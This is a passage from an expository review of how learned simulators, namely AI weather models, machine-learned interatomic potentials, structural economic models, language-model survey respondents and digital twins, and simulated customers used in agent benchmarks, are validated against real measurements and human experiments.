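Some of the extra error doesn't come from mistakes in ERA5. The models forecast averages over grid cells about 25 kilometers wide, while a thermometer measures one spot, which may be on a hill or beside a lake. Even if ERA5 had every cell average right, its differences from the stations could account for the whole 15% to 45%. They would have to be random, unrelated to the forecast errors, and 0.57 to 1.05 times as large as those errors.

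But differences of a fixed size should matter less as forecast errors grow, and Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. At 15 days, errors were about twice as large against the stations as against ERA5, so something else must contribute.

Comparing the models with simulated references gives better evidence of what they learned. Most of the models had trained wholly or largely on ERA5, and they matched ERA5 best. Aurora, which had trained on the output of many weather and climate models, best matched HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast. If ERA5 were simply closer to the real weather, Aurora should have matched it best too.

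No model was the most accurate on every variable when scored against station measurements. AIFS and Aurora had the smallest temperature errors, FourCastNet and GraphCast did best on east–west wind, and AIFS did best on north–south wind.

Rainfall in India gives a clearer sign of copying. ERA5 uses satellite microwave soundings but no rainfall data from India, so its rain there comes largely from ECMWF's physics code. Gupta and colleagues compared forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and GenCast with a rainfall map based on up to 6,995 gauges. The forecasts were closer to ERA5 than to the gauges. They also had about the same mix of light and heavy rain as ERA5, whereas the gauges recorded less light rain and more moderate and heavy rain.

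The gauges miss some rain because of wind and splashing, and Gupta and colleagues think this is the most likely reason the forecasts looked slightly too wet overall. It can't explain why the forecasts had too little heavy rain, because gauges that miss rain would make that shortage look smaller than it is.

### When a new reference changes the ranking

Changing the reference can reverse a ranking even for ordinary temperatures. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored two-day forecasts from four AI models against ERA5, and all four beat ECMWF's conventional ensemble. When they scored the same forecasts against HRES-fc0, the starting states of HRES, the three models trained only on ERA5 had errors 43% to 61% larger than the ensemble's. WeatherNext 2, which had further training on HRES-fc0, had errors 31% smaller than the ensemble's.

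Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, used measurements from 5,778 weather stations as a third reference. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, on forecasts of record heat in 2022. Both models had been trained on HRES-fc0. The table shows how much better or worse their three-day forecasts were than those of ECMWF's conventional ensemble, measured by squared error in the predicted probability of a record.

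| Reference | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | 24% better | 21% better |
| ERA5 | worse | worse |
| Weather stations | 10% better | 7% better |

An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the reverse pattern in 2020. It did worst of all the models against HRES-fc0 but clearly beat the conventional ensemble against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of their training data.

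The two analyses differ even in which heat records were broken. Counting each grid cell and time separately, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat over land in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases are in both. If a model predicts a record found only in HRES-fc0, the prediction is correct when scored against HRES-fc0 and a false alarm when scored against ERA5.

The station readings support the claim that the newer AI models are better at this, but by less than half the margin measured against HRES-fc0. The readings are not fully independent, because both analyses had already used them. This probably doesn't affect the ranking much, since the conventional ensemble started from the same kind of analysis as the AI models.

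Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, also repeated part of their scoring against a second ECMWF analysis and got broadly consistent results. A likely reason is that they first converted each model's forecasts into probabilities, using the relationship between that model's past values and the reference at each grid point. A model that is always 1 degree too warm therefore scores exactly as well as it would without the bias. The scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, which a fixed difference between two analyses can't change, so the results conflict less with those of Van Velthoven and colleagues than they appear to.

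### Starting from data other than ERA5

A model tied to ERA5 may also need starting data that resemble ERA5. This is a problem for real forecasts because ERA5 arrives too late to start them. A preliminary version appears after about five days and the final one after two to three months.

In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) started four AI models from three estimates of the same weather: ERA5, one from the US Global Forecast System (GFS), and one from HealDA, an AI system that reconstructs the weather from observations. Forecasts started from GFS or HealDA generally had larger errors than those started from ERA5. Seo and colleagues say ERA5's states are more compatible with models that learned from it, and don't conclude that ERA5 is more accurate.

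They scored every forecast against ERA5, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from compatibility. A forecast that starts from ERA5 begins with no error, while one that starts from GFS begins with the whole difference between the two analyses, so some gap would appear even for a model with no dependence on ERA5. Scoring the same forecasts at weather stations would help separate the effect of compatibility from that of the initial error.

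Seo and colleagues propose DADA, a method that adjusts the starting data to suit the model. It makes a small change to the GFS state from six hours before the intended start, then runs the forecasting model forward to six hours after it. A second network translates the predicted states into the readings that instruments should have given. DADA then revises the change to bring those readings closer to the real ones.

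This closed much of the gap in short-range forecasts. But the main tests used observations from up to six hours after the start, which a forecaster would have to wait for, and the translating network had been trained on ERA5. Correcting the starting data toward scattered ERA5 values worked even better than using observations. That fits the compatibility explanation, but one would also expect it when forecasts are scored against ERA5.

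### Models trained on observations

Developers can avoid some of a reanalysis's errors by training on measurements. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes a successor to WeatherNext 2 that learned partly from station readings of temperature and humidity, and from rainfall estimates based on satellite radar. Its errors were substantially smaller even at places whose stations it had not trained on. Testing at such places matters because a model could reduce its errors at the training stations by learning their peculiarities, such as a thermometer in a warm courtyard.

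*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes ObsCast, a system that uses no physics-based model. One network turns scattered observations into complete weather maps of the contiguous United States, and a second learns to predict these maps from raw observations. The study reports errors at training and held-out stations, alongside those of HRRR, a physics-based US model with a 3-kilometer grid. Both ObsCast and HRRR had larger temperature errors over the mountainous West, so the cause is probably the terrain rather than HRRR's physics. ObsCast's forecasts can still inherit errors from the first network, because the second network learns from its maps.

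Training on raw observations is difficult because they are irregular in space and time. *DAWP* (2025) describes a weakness of earlier models, which took scattered observations as input and produced complete maps. In a rollout, such a model has to take its own complete maps as input, although it was trained on scattered observations.

### Potentials trained on quantum calculations

Materials scientists have the same problem with machine-learned interatomic potentials, which are networks that take the positions of atoms and predict their energy and the force on each one. Scientists use these forces to simulate a solid or a liquid by moving the atoms a little at a time.

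The training data come from density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a material's energy from the density of its electrons instead of tracking every electron separately. DFT would be exact if physicists knew the formula for one part of the energy, the exchange-correlation functional, but they have to approximate it. The standard approximation for materials has long been PBE.

According to *Matlantis-PFP v8* (2026), which presents a commercial potential, PBE's values for the energy of forming a crystal differ from measurements by 50 to 200 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. The latest networks differ from PBE by only tens of meV, so a network could match PBE more closely without getting any closer to experiment. The developers therefore trained on r2SCAN, a newer functional that agrees better with measurements.

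DFT's accuracy also varies by property. It predicts the spacing of atoms in a crystal better than the crystal's stiffness, as *Are universal machine learning interatomic potentials (uMLIPs) a real alternative* (2026) notes.

Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested fourteen potentials on 1.45 million alloy structures from AFLOW, a DFT database that none of them had trained on. AFLOW and two other DFT databases differed by a median of 6 to 8 meV per atom and a mean of 16 to 30. The best potential already agreed with AFLOW as closely as one of the other databases did. Comparing that potential with more DFT data can't show whether it has improved further, so the next test has to use experimental measurements.

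In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) compared six potentials with measurements of about 1,500 minerals, simulating each mineral at its measured temperature and pressure. Two potentials, CHGNet and M3GNet, failed on more than 85% of the minerals, either because the simulation broke down or because a prediction was off by more than 100%. The other four predicted density with average errors of up to about 10%, but Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error at 2% to 3%. These averages leave out the failures, so they make the potentials that failed most look more accurate than they are.

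Orb completed every simulation and was among the best at predicting density, but its errors in stiffness exceeded 80%. Stiffness depends on how quickly the forces change as a crystal deforms, and a network can predict the forces well but get this rate of change wrong.

### Separating the theory's error from the network's

A poor match with experiment doesn't show whether the network copied DFT's errors or added its own. To find out, researchers need the network's prediction, the DFT value and the measurement for the same property of the same material:

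network − experiment = (network − DFT) + (DFT − experiment)

The second bracket is the error in the theory, which a perfect copy of the simulator would also have. The first bracket is the error the network added, which can make the total error larger or smaller.

Mannan and colleagues did this for ten minerals. The networks' densities were off by 5.2% on average, compared with 2.5% for DFT. For the shear modulus, which measures resistance to a sideways push, the errors for calcite were 188.6% for the network and 2.0% for DFT, and those for lead were −537.2% and 14.7%. Nearly all the error in these two cases came from the network rather than from DFT. On the usual sign convention, an error of −537% means the predicted modulus was negative, which is impossible for a stable crystal, so the prediction can be rejected without an experiment.

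The density comparison is harder to interpret. Standard DFT values describe atoms at rest at absolute zero, while the networks' densities came from simulations at real temperatures, at which most materials expand. Temperature may therefore account for some of the difference between 5.2% and 2.5%.

Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026) give a fuller comparison in *Errors that matter*, using measurements of 222 molecules and 44 solids. The table shows typical errors against experiment for PBE itself and for two networks trained on calculations from the same database, one on PBE calculations and the other on r2SCAN calculations.

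| Property | PBE calculation | Network trained on PBE | Network trained on r2SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy to split a molecule into atoms (eV/atom) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Energy to split a solid into atoms (eV/atom) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Spacing of a crystal's repeating unit (ångströms) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Resistance to compression (gigapascals) | 16.5 | 18.4 | 11.5 |

In the first two rows, the PBE network's error is about twice that of PBE, and changing the theory didn't help. Most of this error therefore seems to come from the networks. Kellner and colleagues explain that the training data mostly contain slightly disturbed solids, while these energies also depend on isolated atoms. The networks failed because they lacked suitable examples, which is different from learning an artifact.

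The spacing of atoms shows the opposite pattern. The PBE network's error is the same size as PBE's, which could be a coincidence, since errors of equal size can still be different errors. But the network's error falls by more than half when only the theory behind the data changes, which is good evidence that the network inherited the error from PBE. Resistance to compression shows a similar but weaker pattern.

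UniFFBench also found errors that may come from how people assembled the training data. One widely used database applies a correction to the energies of eight metals, including iron and nickel, but only in materials that contain oxygen or fluorine, a rule with no counterpart in nature. A network trained on the mixture has to fit two incompatible sets of energies, and Mannan and colleagues blame this for large errors in some pairs of metal atoms that are common in the data. They could test this explanation by retraining a network on data that treat all materials alike.

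DFT is the right reference for studying only the errors a network adds, but an average can hide the important ones. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared the forces from eleven potentials with those from DFT. One of them, MACE, had an average error of 0.23 electronvolts per ångström over all atoms, but 0.49 for atoms under strong forces. These atoms are a minority in the data, but they largely determine how a material changes, for example when an atom moves from one site to another.

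### Measurements that helped to build the simulator

A measurement is a weaker test if it has already influenced the simulator. Many crystal structures in DFT databases come from experiments, so a network has often trained on roughly the right arrangement of atoms. Materials scientists also prefer r2SCAN partly because it agrees with known measurements, so its success on those measurements is unsurprising.

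Kellner and colleagues combined five networks, each trained on a different version of DFT, and weighted them to best match experimental measurements of molecules and solids. They then tested the combination on liquids, which they had not used to choose the weights. Its typical error in density was 0.44 grams per cubic centimeter, the same as that of the best single network, and errors tended to be larger where the networks disagreed more. Another weighting had an error of 0.35, but they declined to recommend it because they would have been choosing it after seeing the test results.

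For several liquids, the measurements are doubtful, so a model that disagrees with them may be right. Earlier publications report that one measured feature of molten salt is untrustworthy and that the data for scandium and vanadium contain sizable errors.

Measurements also cover only part of what people want to predict. UniFFBench contains only minerals, so its results may not hold for alloys or glasses, and the weather stations in these studies measure conditions near the ground. In the AIMIP comparison, the AI models' predictions differed when Henn and colleagues raised ocean temperatures by 2 or 4 degrees. No measurements exist for oceans that warm, so the only guide to a plausible answer is the output of physics-based climate models.

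## Predicting experiments on people

A social simulator is a program that predicts how people will behave. A structural economic model describes what people want and what they can afford, then calculates which choices suit them best. An agent-based model simulates many individuals who follow simple rules, such as drivers who brake when the car ahead slows down, and shows what happens when they interact. More recently, researchers have asked language models to answer as particular people would. Researchers can check any of these simulators by comparing its predictions with the results of an experiment on real people.

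Regularities in human behavior are harder to test than physical ones because people respond to policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, since people will change how they make decisions in response to it. Suppose shoppers buy twice as much coffee as usual during a rare half-price sale, and many of them are stocking up because they know the sale will end. A model fitted to those sales would predict that a permanent price cut doubles sales for good, but the actual increase would be smaller because shoppers would no longer need to stock up.

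Economists responded by building structural models whose parameters describe tastes and technology, which a new policy should leave unchanged. A good fit to past data can't show that the parameters would stay the same under a new policy.

A language model may also "predict" an experiment by repeating a result from its training data, which include much of the published research on human behavior.

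### A school subsidy missing from the data

In 1997 Mexico started PROGRESA, a program that paid poor rural families whose children attended school. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to the program and 186 to a control group. Payments to the first group began in the fall of 1998 and came to about a quarter of an average family's income.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, a study they published in final form in 2006, used this experiment to test a structural model. Each year, the parents in the model decide whether to have another child, and which of their children go to school, work for pay or stay at home. They choose the option with the highest value:

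value of an option = satisfaction this year + δ·(expected value of the best choices from next year on)

Here δ discounts the future. Satisfaction depends on the family's consumption, the number of children, and the children's schooling and time at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated the model from control families in 1997 and 1998 and from treatment families in 1997, before the subsidy began. They held out only the treatment families' behavior while they received it.

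The families in the fitting data received no subsidy and all faced the same price of school, but their children could earn different amounts. Suppose a family with an income of 10,000 pesos, whose child could earn 6,000, is offered a school subsidy of 2,000. It will have 12,000 pesos if the child goes to school and 16,000 if the child works. An unsubsidized family with an income of 12,000 and a child who could earn 4,000 faces the same choice. The behavior of such families shows how the first family should respond, provided that parents treat a peso of subsidy like any other peso. Todd and Wolpin had to assume this because testing it would have required data from subsidized families.

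A held-out treatment is a discriminating test because a model that learned only how attendance varies with age, sex and past schooling would predict no change. Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier test of this kind, in which a firm suddenly offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A structural model fitted to pre-offer data predicted the departures better than a purely statistical model did.

These results are for children aged 12 to 15. The ranges for the measured effect come from three ways of calculating it, and those for the predicted effect come from three groups of families.

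| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance with the subsidy, measured | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Attendance with the subsidy, predicted | 74.9% | 77.1% |
| Effect of the subsidy, measured | 7.9 to 11.5 points | 3.1 to 6.8 points |
| Effect of the subsidy, predicted | 6.4 to 10.1 points | 7.7 to 10.8 points |

The predicted attendance rates are within a percentage point of the measured ones, but the predicted effect for boys is too large, and the good match for girls is partly luck. Todd and Wolpin calculated the predicted effects in the table by subtracting measured attendance from predicted attendance. When they instead compared predictions for the same children with and without the subsidy, the effect was 11 to 12 points for both sexes. The model underestimates attendance without the subsidy (68.8% for control boys in 1998, against a measured 72.5%) and probably overestimates the subsidy's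 effect, so the two errors largely cancel.

The poor result for boys may be due to chance. In 1998, attendance was 3.8 points higher among the 262 subsidized boys than among the 182 control boys, with a rough 95% interval of −4 to 12. Todd and Wolpin restricted their sample to families without land. They note that in the full sample the effect for boys was larger and similar to the effect for girls.

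The sample was too small to make full use of a very good design. The 1998 difference between subsidized and control children provides almost no evidence for a true effect of 11 points over no effect. The girls' result is about 3.5 times as probable under an 11-point effect as under no effect, but the boys' result is only about a third as probable, so the combined likelihood ratio is about 1.2. The rise in attendance between 1997 and 1998 within the subsidized villages fits the model better, but it also includes the effects of anything else that changed that year.

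Todd and Wolpin also predicted the effects of untried policies. According to the model, if Mexico dropped the payments for grades 3 to 5 and raised the others by 43%, the gain in schooling would be about 25% larger at the same cost. The experiment gives little support for this forecast. The model did worst on children aged 13 to 15 who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, overpredicting attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys. The effect of the redesigned subsidy would depend heavily on children like these.

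### Language models as survey respondents

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could predict the results of survey experiments. The researchers collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They asked GPT-4 how various Americans would respond to the text each experimental group had read, and took the difference between two groups' average simulated answers as the predicted effect. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

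The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with slightly different numbers of effects and participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 can't have memorized their results. Its training data could still have included similar experiments. Forecasting from similar experiments is legitimate, but it may not work for a really new kind of treatment. The correlation was lower on 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large studies that test many treatments at once), but human experts did no better on those.

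TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (August 2026) describes another test in which the model could not have remembered the results. GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers to new questions before anyone had answered them.

The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* paper. Doubling every effect leaves the correlation unchanged, just as a constant bias did in the robot comparisons. But the error matters for planning experiments, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people needed, which reduces an intended 80% chance of detecting the effect to about 29%.

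### Why average effects are easier to predict than individuals

One can write the answer of person i in a survey experiment as

answer = a + t·x + d

where a is the average answer without the treatment, t is the treatment's average effect, x is 1 for people who received it and 0 for the others, and d is how much person i differs from the average. If a simulator makes a too high by the same amount in both groups, the error disappears when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The individual differences also average out in large random groups. Predicting an average effect therefore requires only t, while predicting what a particular person will answer requires d as well.

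Suppose half of people answer 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, the other half answer 6, and a persuasive message raises everyone's answer by half a point. A simulator that predicts 4 for every person without the message and 4.5 with it gets the average effect right but shows none of the differences between people.

The spread of the answers needs a separate check because researchers often report an effect in standard deviations. The real answers in this example have a standard deviation of 2, so the half-point effect is 0.25 standard deviations. If a simulator reproduced the half-point effect but its answers had a standard deviation of 1, the effect would be 0.5 standard deviations. The simulator would also make the public look much less divided than it is.

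### Digital twins of individuals

A digital twin is a model that is supposed to answer as one particular person would. *Twin-2K-500*, a 2025 dataset, contains the answers of about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and other matters. A language model receives one person's answers as text and predicts that person's answers to other questions. *Twin-2K-500* reports that the twins were 72% accurate in the first tests, which is 88% of the accuracy of predicting people's answers from the ones they gave when first asked the same questions.

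Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. Each twin answered the same questions as its human counterpart. Accuracy is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the range of the scale, so an average error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.83. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, calculated across people for each outcome, measures how well the twins predict who will answer high and who will answer low.

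| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% for a model that knew nothing about the person. All the personal information improved accuracy by just over one percentage point. It improved the correlation more, and Peng and colleagues explain how that can happen. Suppose two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins given all the personal information might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

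The correlation is still low. The best version Peng and colleagues tried reached 0.232, and their tests included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A simulator that gives everyone the average answer to each question can do well on that measure, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to the same questions.

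The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking only eight to ten people. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income.

Peng and colleagues found signs that the twins rely on published research. People tend to keep whichever option is preselected, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but none in a newly designed one. A simulator that had learned why people stick with defaults should have shown the effect in both. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this comparison alone is modest evidence. But in other studies in the project, the twins also followed the literature when it supported a clear prediction. The twins failed to match people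 on factual questions too, because they tended to answer everything correctly and people didn't.

More recent work has had similar trouble predicting individuals. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gave models a person's own writing and asked them to predict that person's scores on a personality questionnaire. Many of the models predicted scores close to the population average, which produces a low average error because most people score near it. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

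Training on past experiments may help models match the spread of human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies held out of the training, the models matched the distribution of human answers 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). A better match to the distribution doesn't show that the models can tell one person from another.

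Researchers can also use simulated answers without assuming they are accurate. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) treat the predictions as an extra measurement within a real experiment and correct them with the human answers, much as roboticists correct simulated trials with real ones. The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individuals. With the best possible weighting and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of an estimated average falls by the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers. A correlation of 0.2 would reduce the variance by only 4%, making a survey of 1,000 people about as precise as one of 1,040.

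### Testing agents on simulated customers

Developers use language models to play customers when they train or test AI agents for customer service. In τ-bench, a common test, an agent handles a simulated customer's request to a shop or an airline, such as returning an order or changing a flight. A program then checks whether the shop's or airline's database ended up in the right state. In 2026, two groups ran the same tasks with people as the customers.

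In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, measured by the agent's success rate in five runs with a simulated customer. They recruited nine groups of people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, eight with about 40 people each and one with 22. The agent and the original simulated customer were both GPT-4o.

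The agent's average success rate was 50% with simulated customers, by design, and 45.2% with the American participants. The difference was larger on some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had always failed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated customer, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

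Some of the first gap probably comes from task selection. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row, so new runs with the same simulated customer would also have scored above 0%. Task selection can't easily explain the second gap, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, and its success rate on new runs of the 60% tasks should have risen toward that average. With only three tasks per level, though, one unusual task could have a large effect.

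The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A test with one simulated customer would not have revealed this difference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a broader comparison with 451 people, all 165 tasks and 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Picking the highest of 31 results exaggerates the gap, but most of the general-purpose models also gave higher success rates than people did. Four models trained to imitate people gave lower rates. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models'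 difficulty following complicated instructions, since their behavior wasn't especially realistic.

The table compares some habits of the human customers with those of GPT-4o, as percentages of the messages they sent.

| Habit | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

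Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were about twice as likely as people to use polite wording or ask a question.

An agent could learn to rely on several of these habits. Simulated customers tend to give their name, email address and order number at once, so an agent trained with them has little reason to learn which details to ask for. They are also patient, and when something goes wrong they often suggest another approach, while a person may complain or blame the agent. The agent therefore gets less practice at noticing and fixing its own mistakes. An agent used to long, polite messages may also misread a short, irritated one.

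Neither study trained an agent on simulated customers, so this is a reasonable concern rather than a finding. To test it, researchers could train one agent with simulated customers who volunteer everything and another with simulated customers who answer only what the agent asks, then compare how the two agents perform with real people.

The human results aren't a perfect reference either. The participants were playing a role from written instructions, and most were paid crowd workers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% of those with simulated customers. A participant may misread the instructions or leave out a request, but someone returning their own shoes knows what they want. The agent might therefore do better with real customers than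 with these participants, or worse if real customers are less patient.

The program that scores the conversations also makes errors. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues said the agent had completed the task in 71% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. An agent trained on the program's scores could therefore learn the program's quirks even if every customer were human.

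Correcting one habit at a time isn't enough to make the simulated customers lifelike. Seshadri and colleagues reduced some of the largest gaps by instructing the simulated customer to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues tested a fuller set of instructions, based on their findings, with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some habits became more like people's, but the average gap in success rates, weighted across levels of difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to check whether the agents still rank in the same order.
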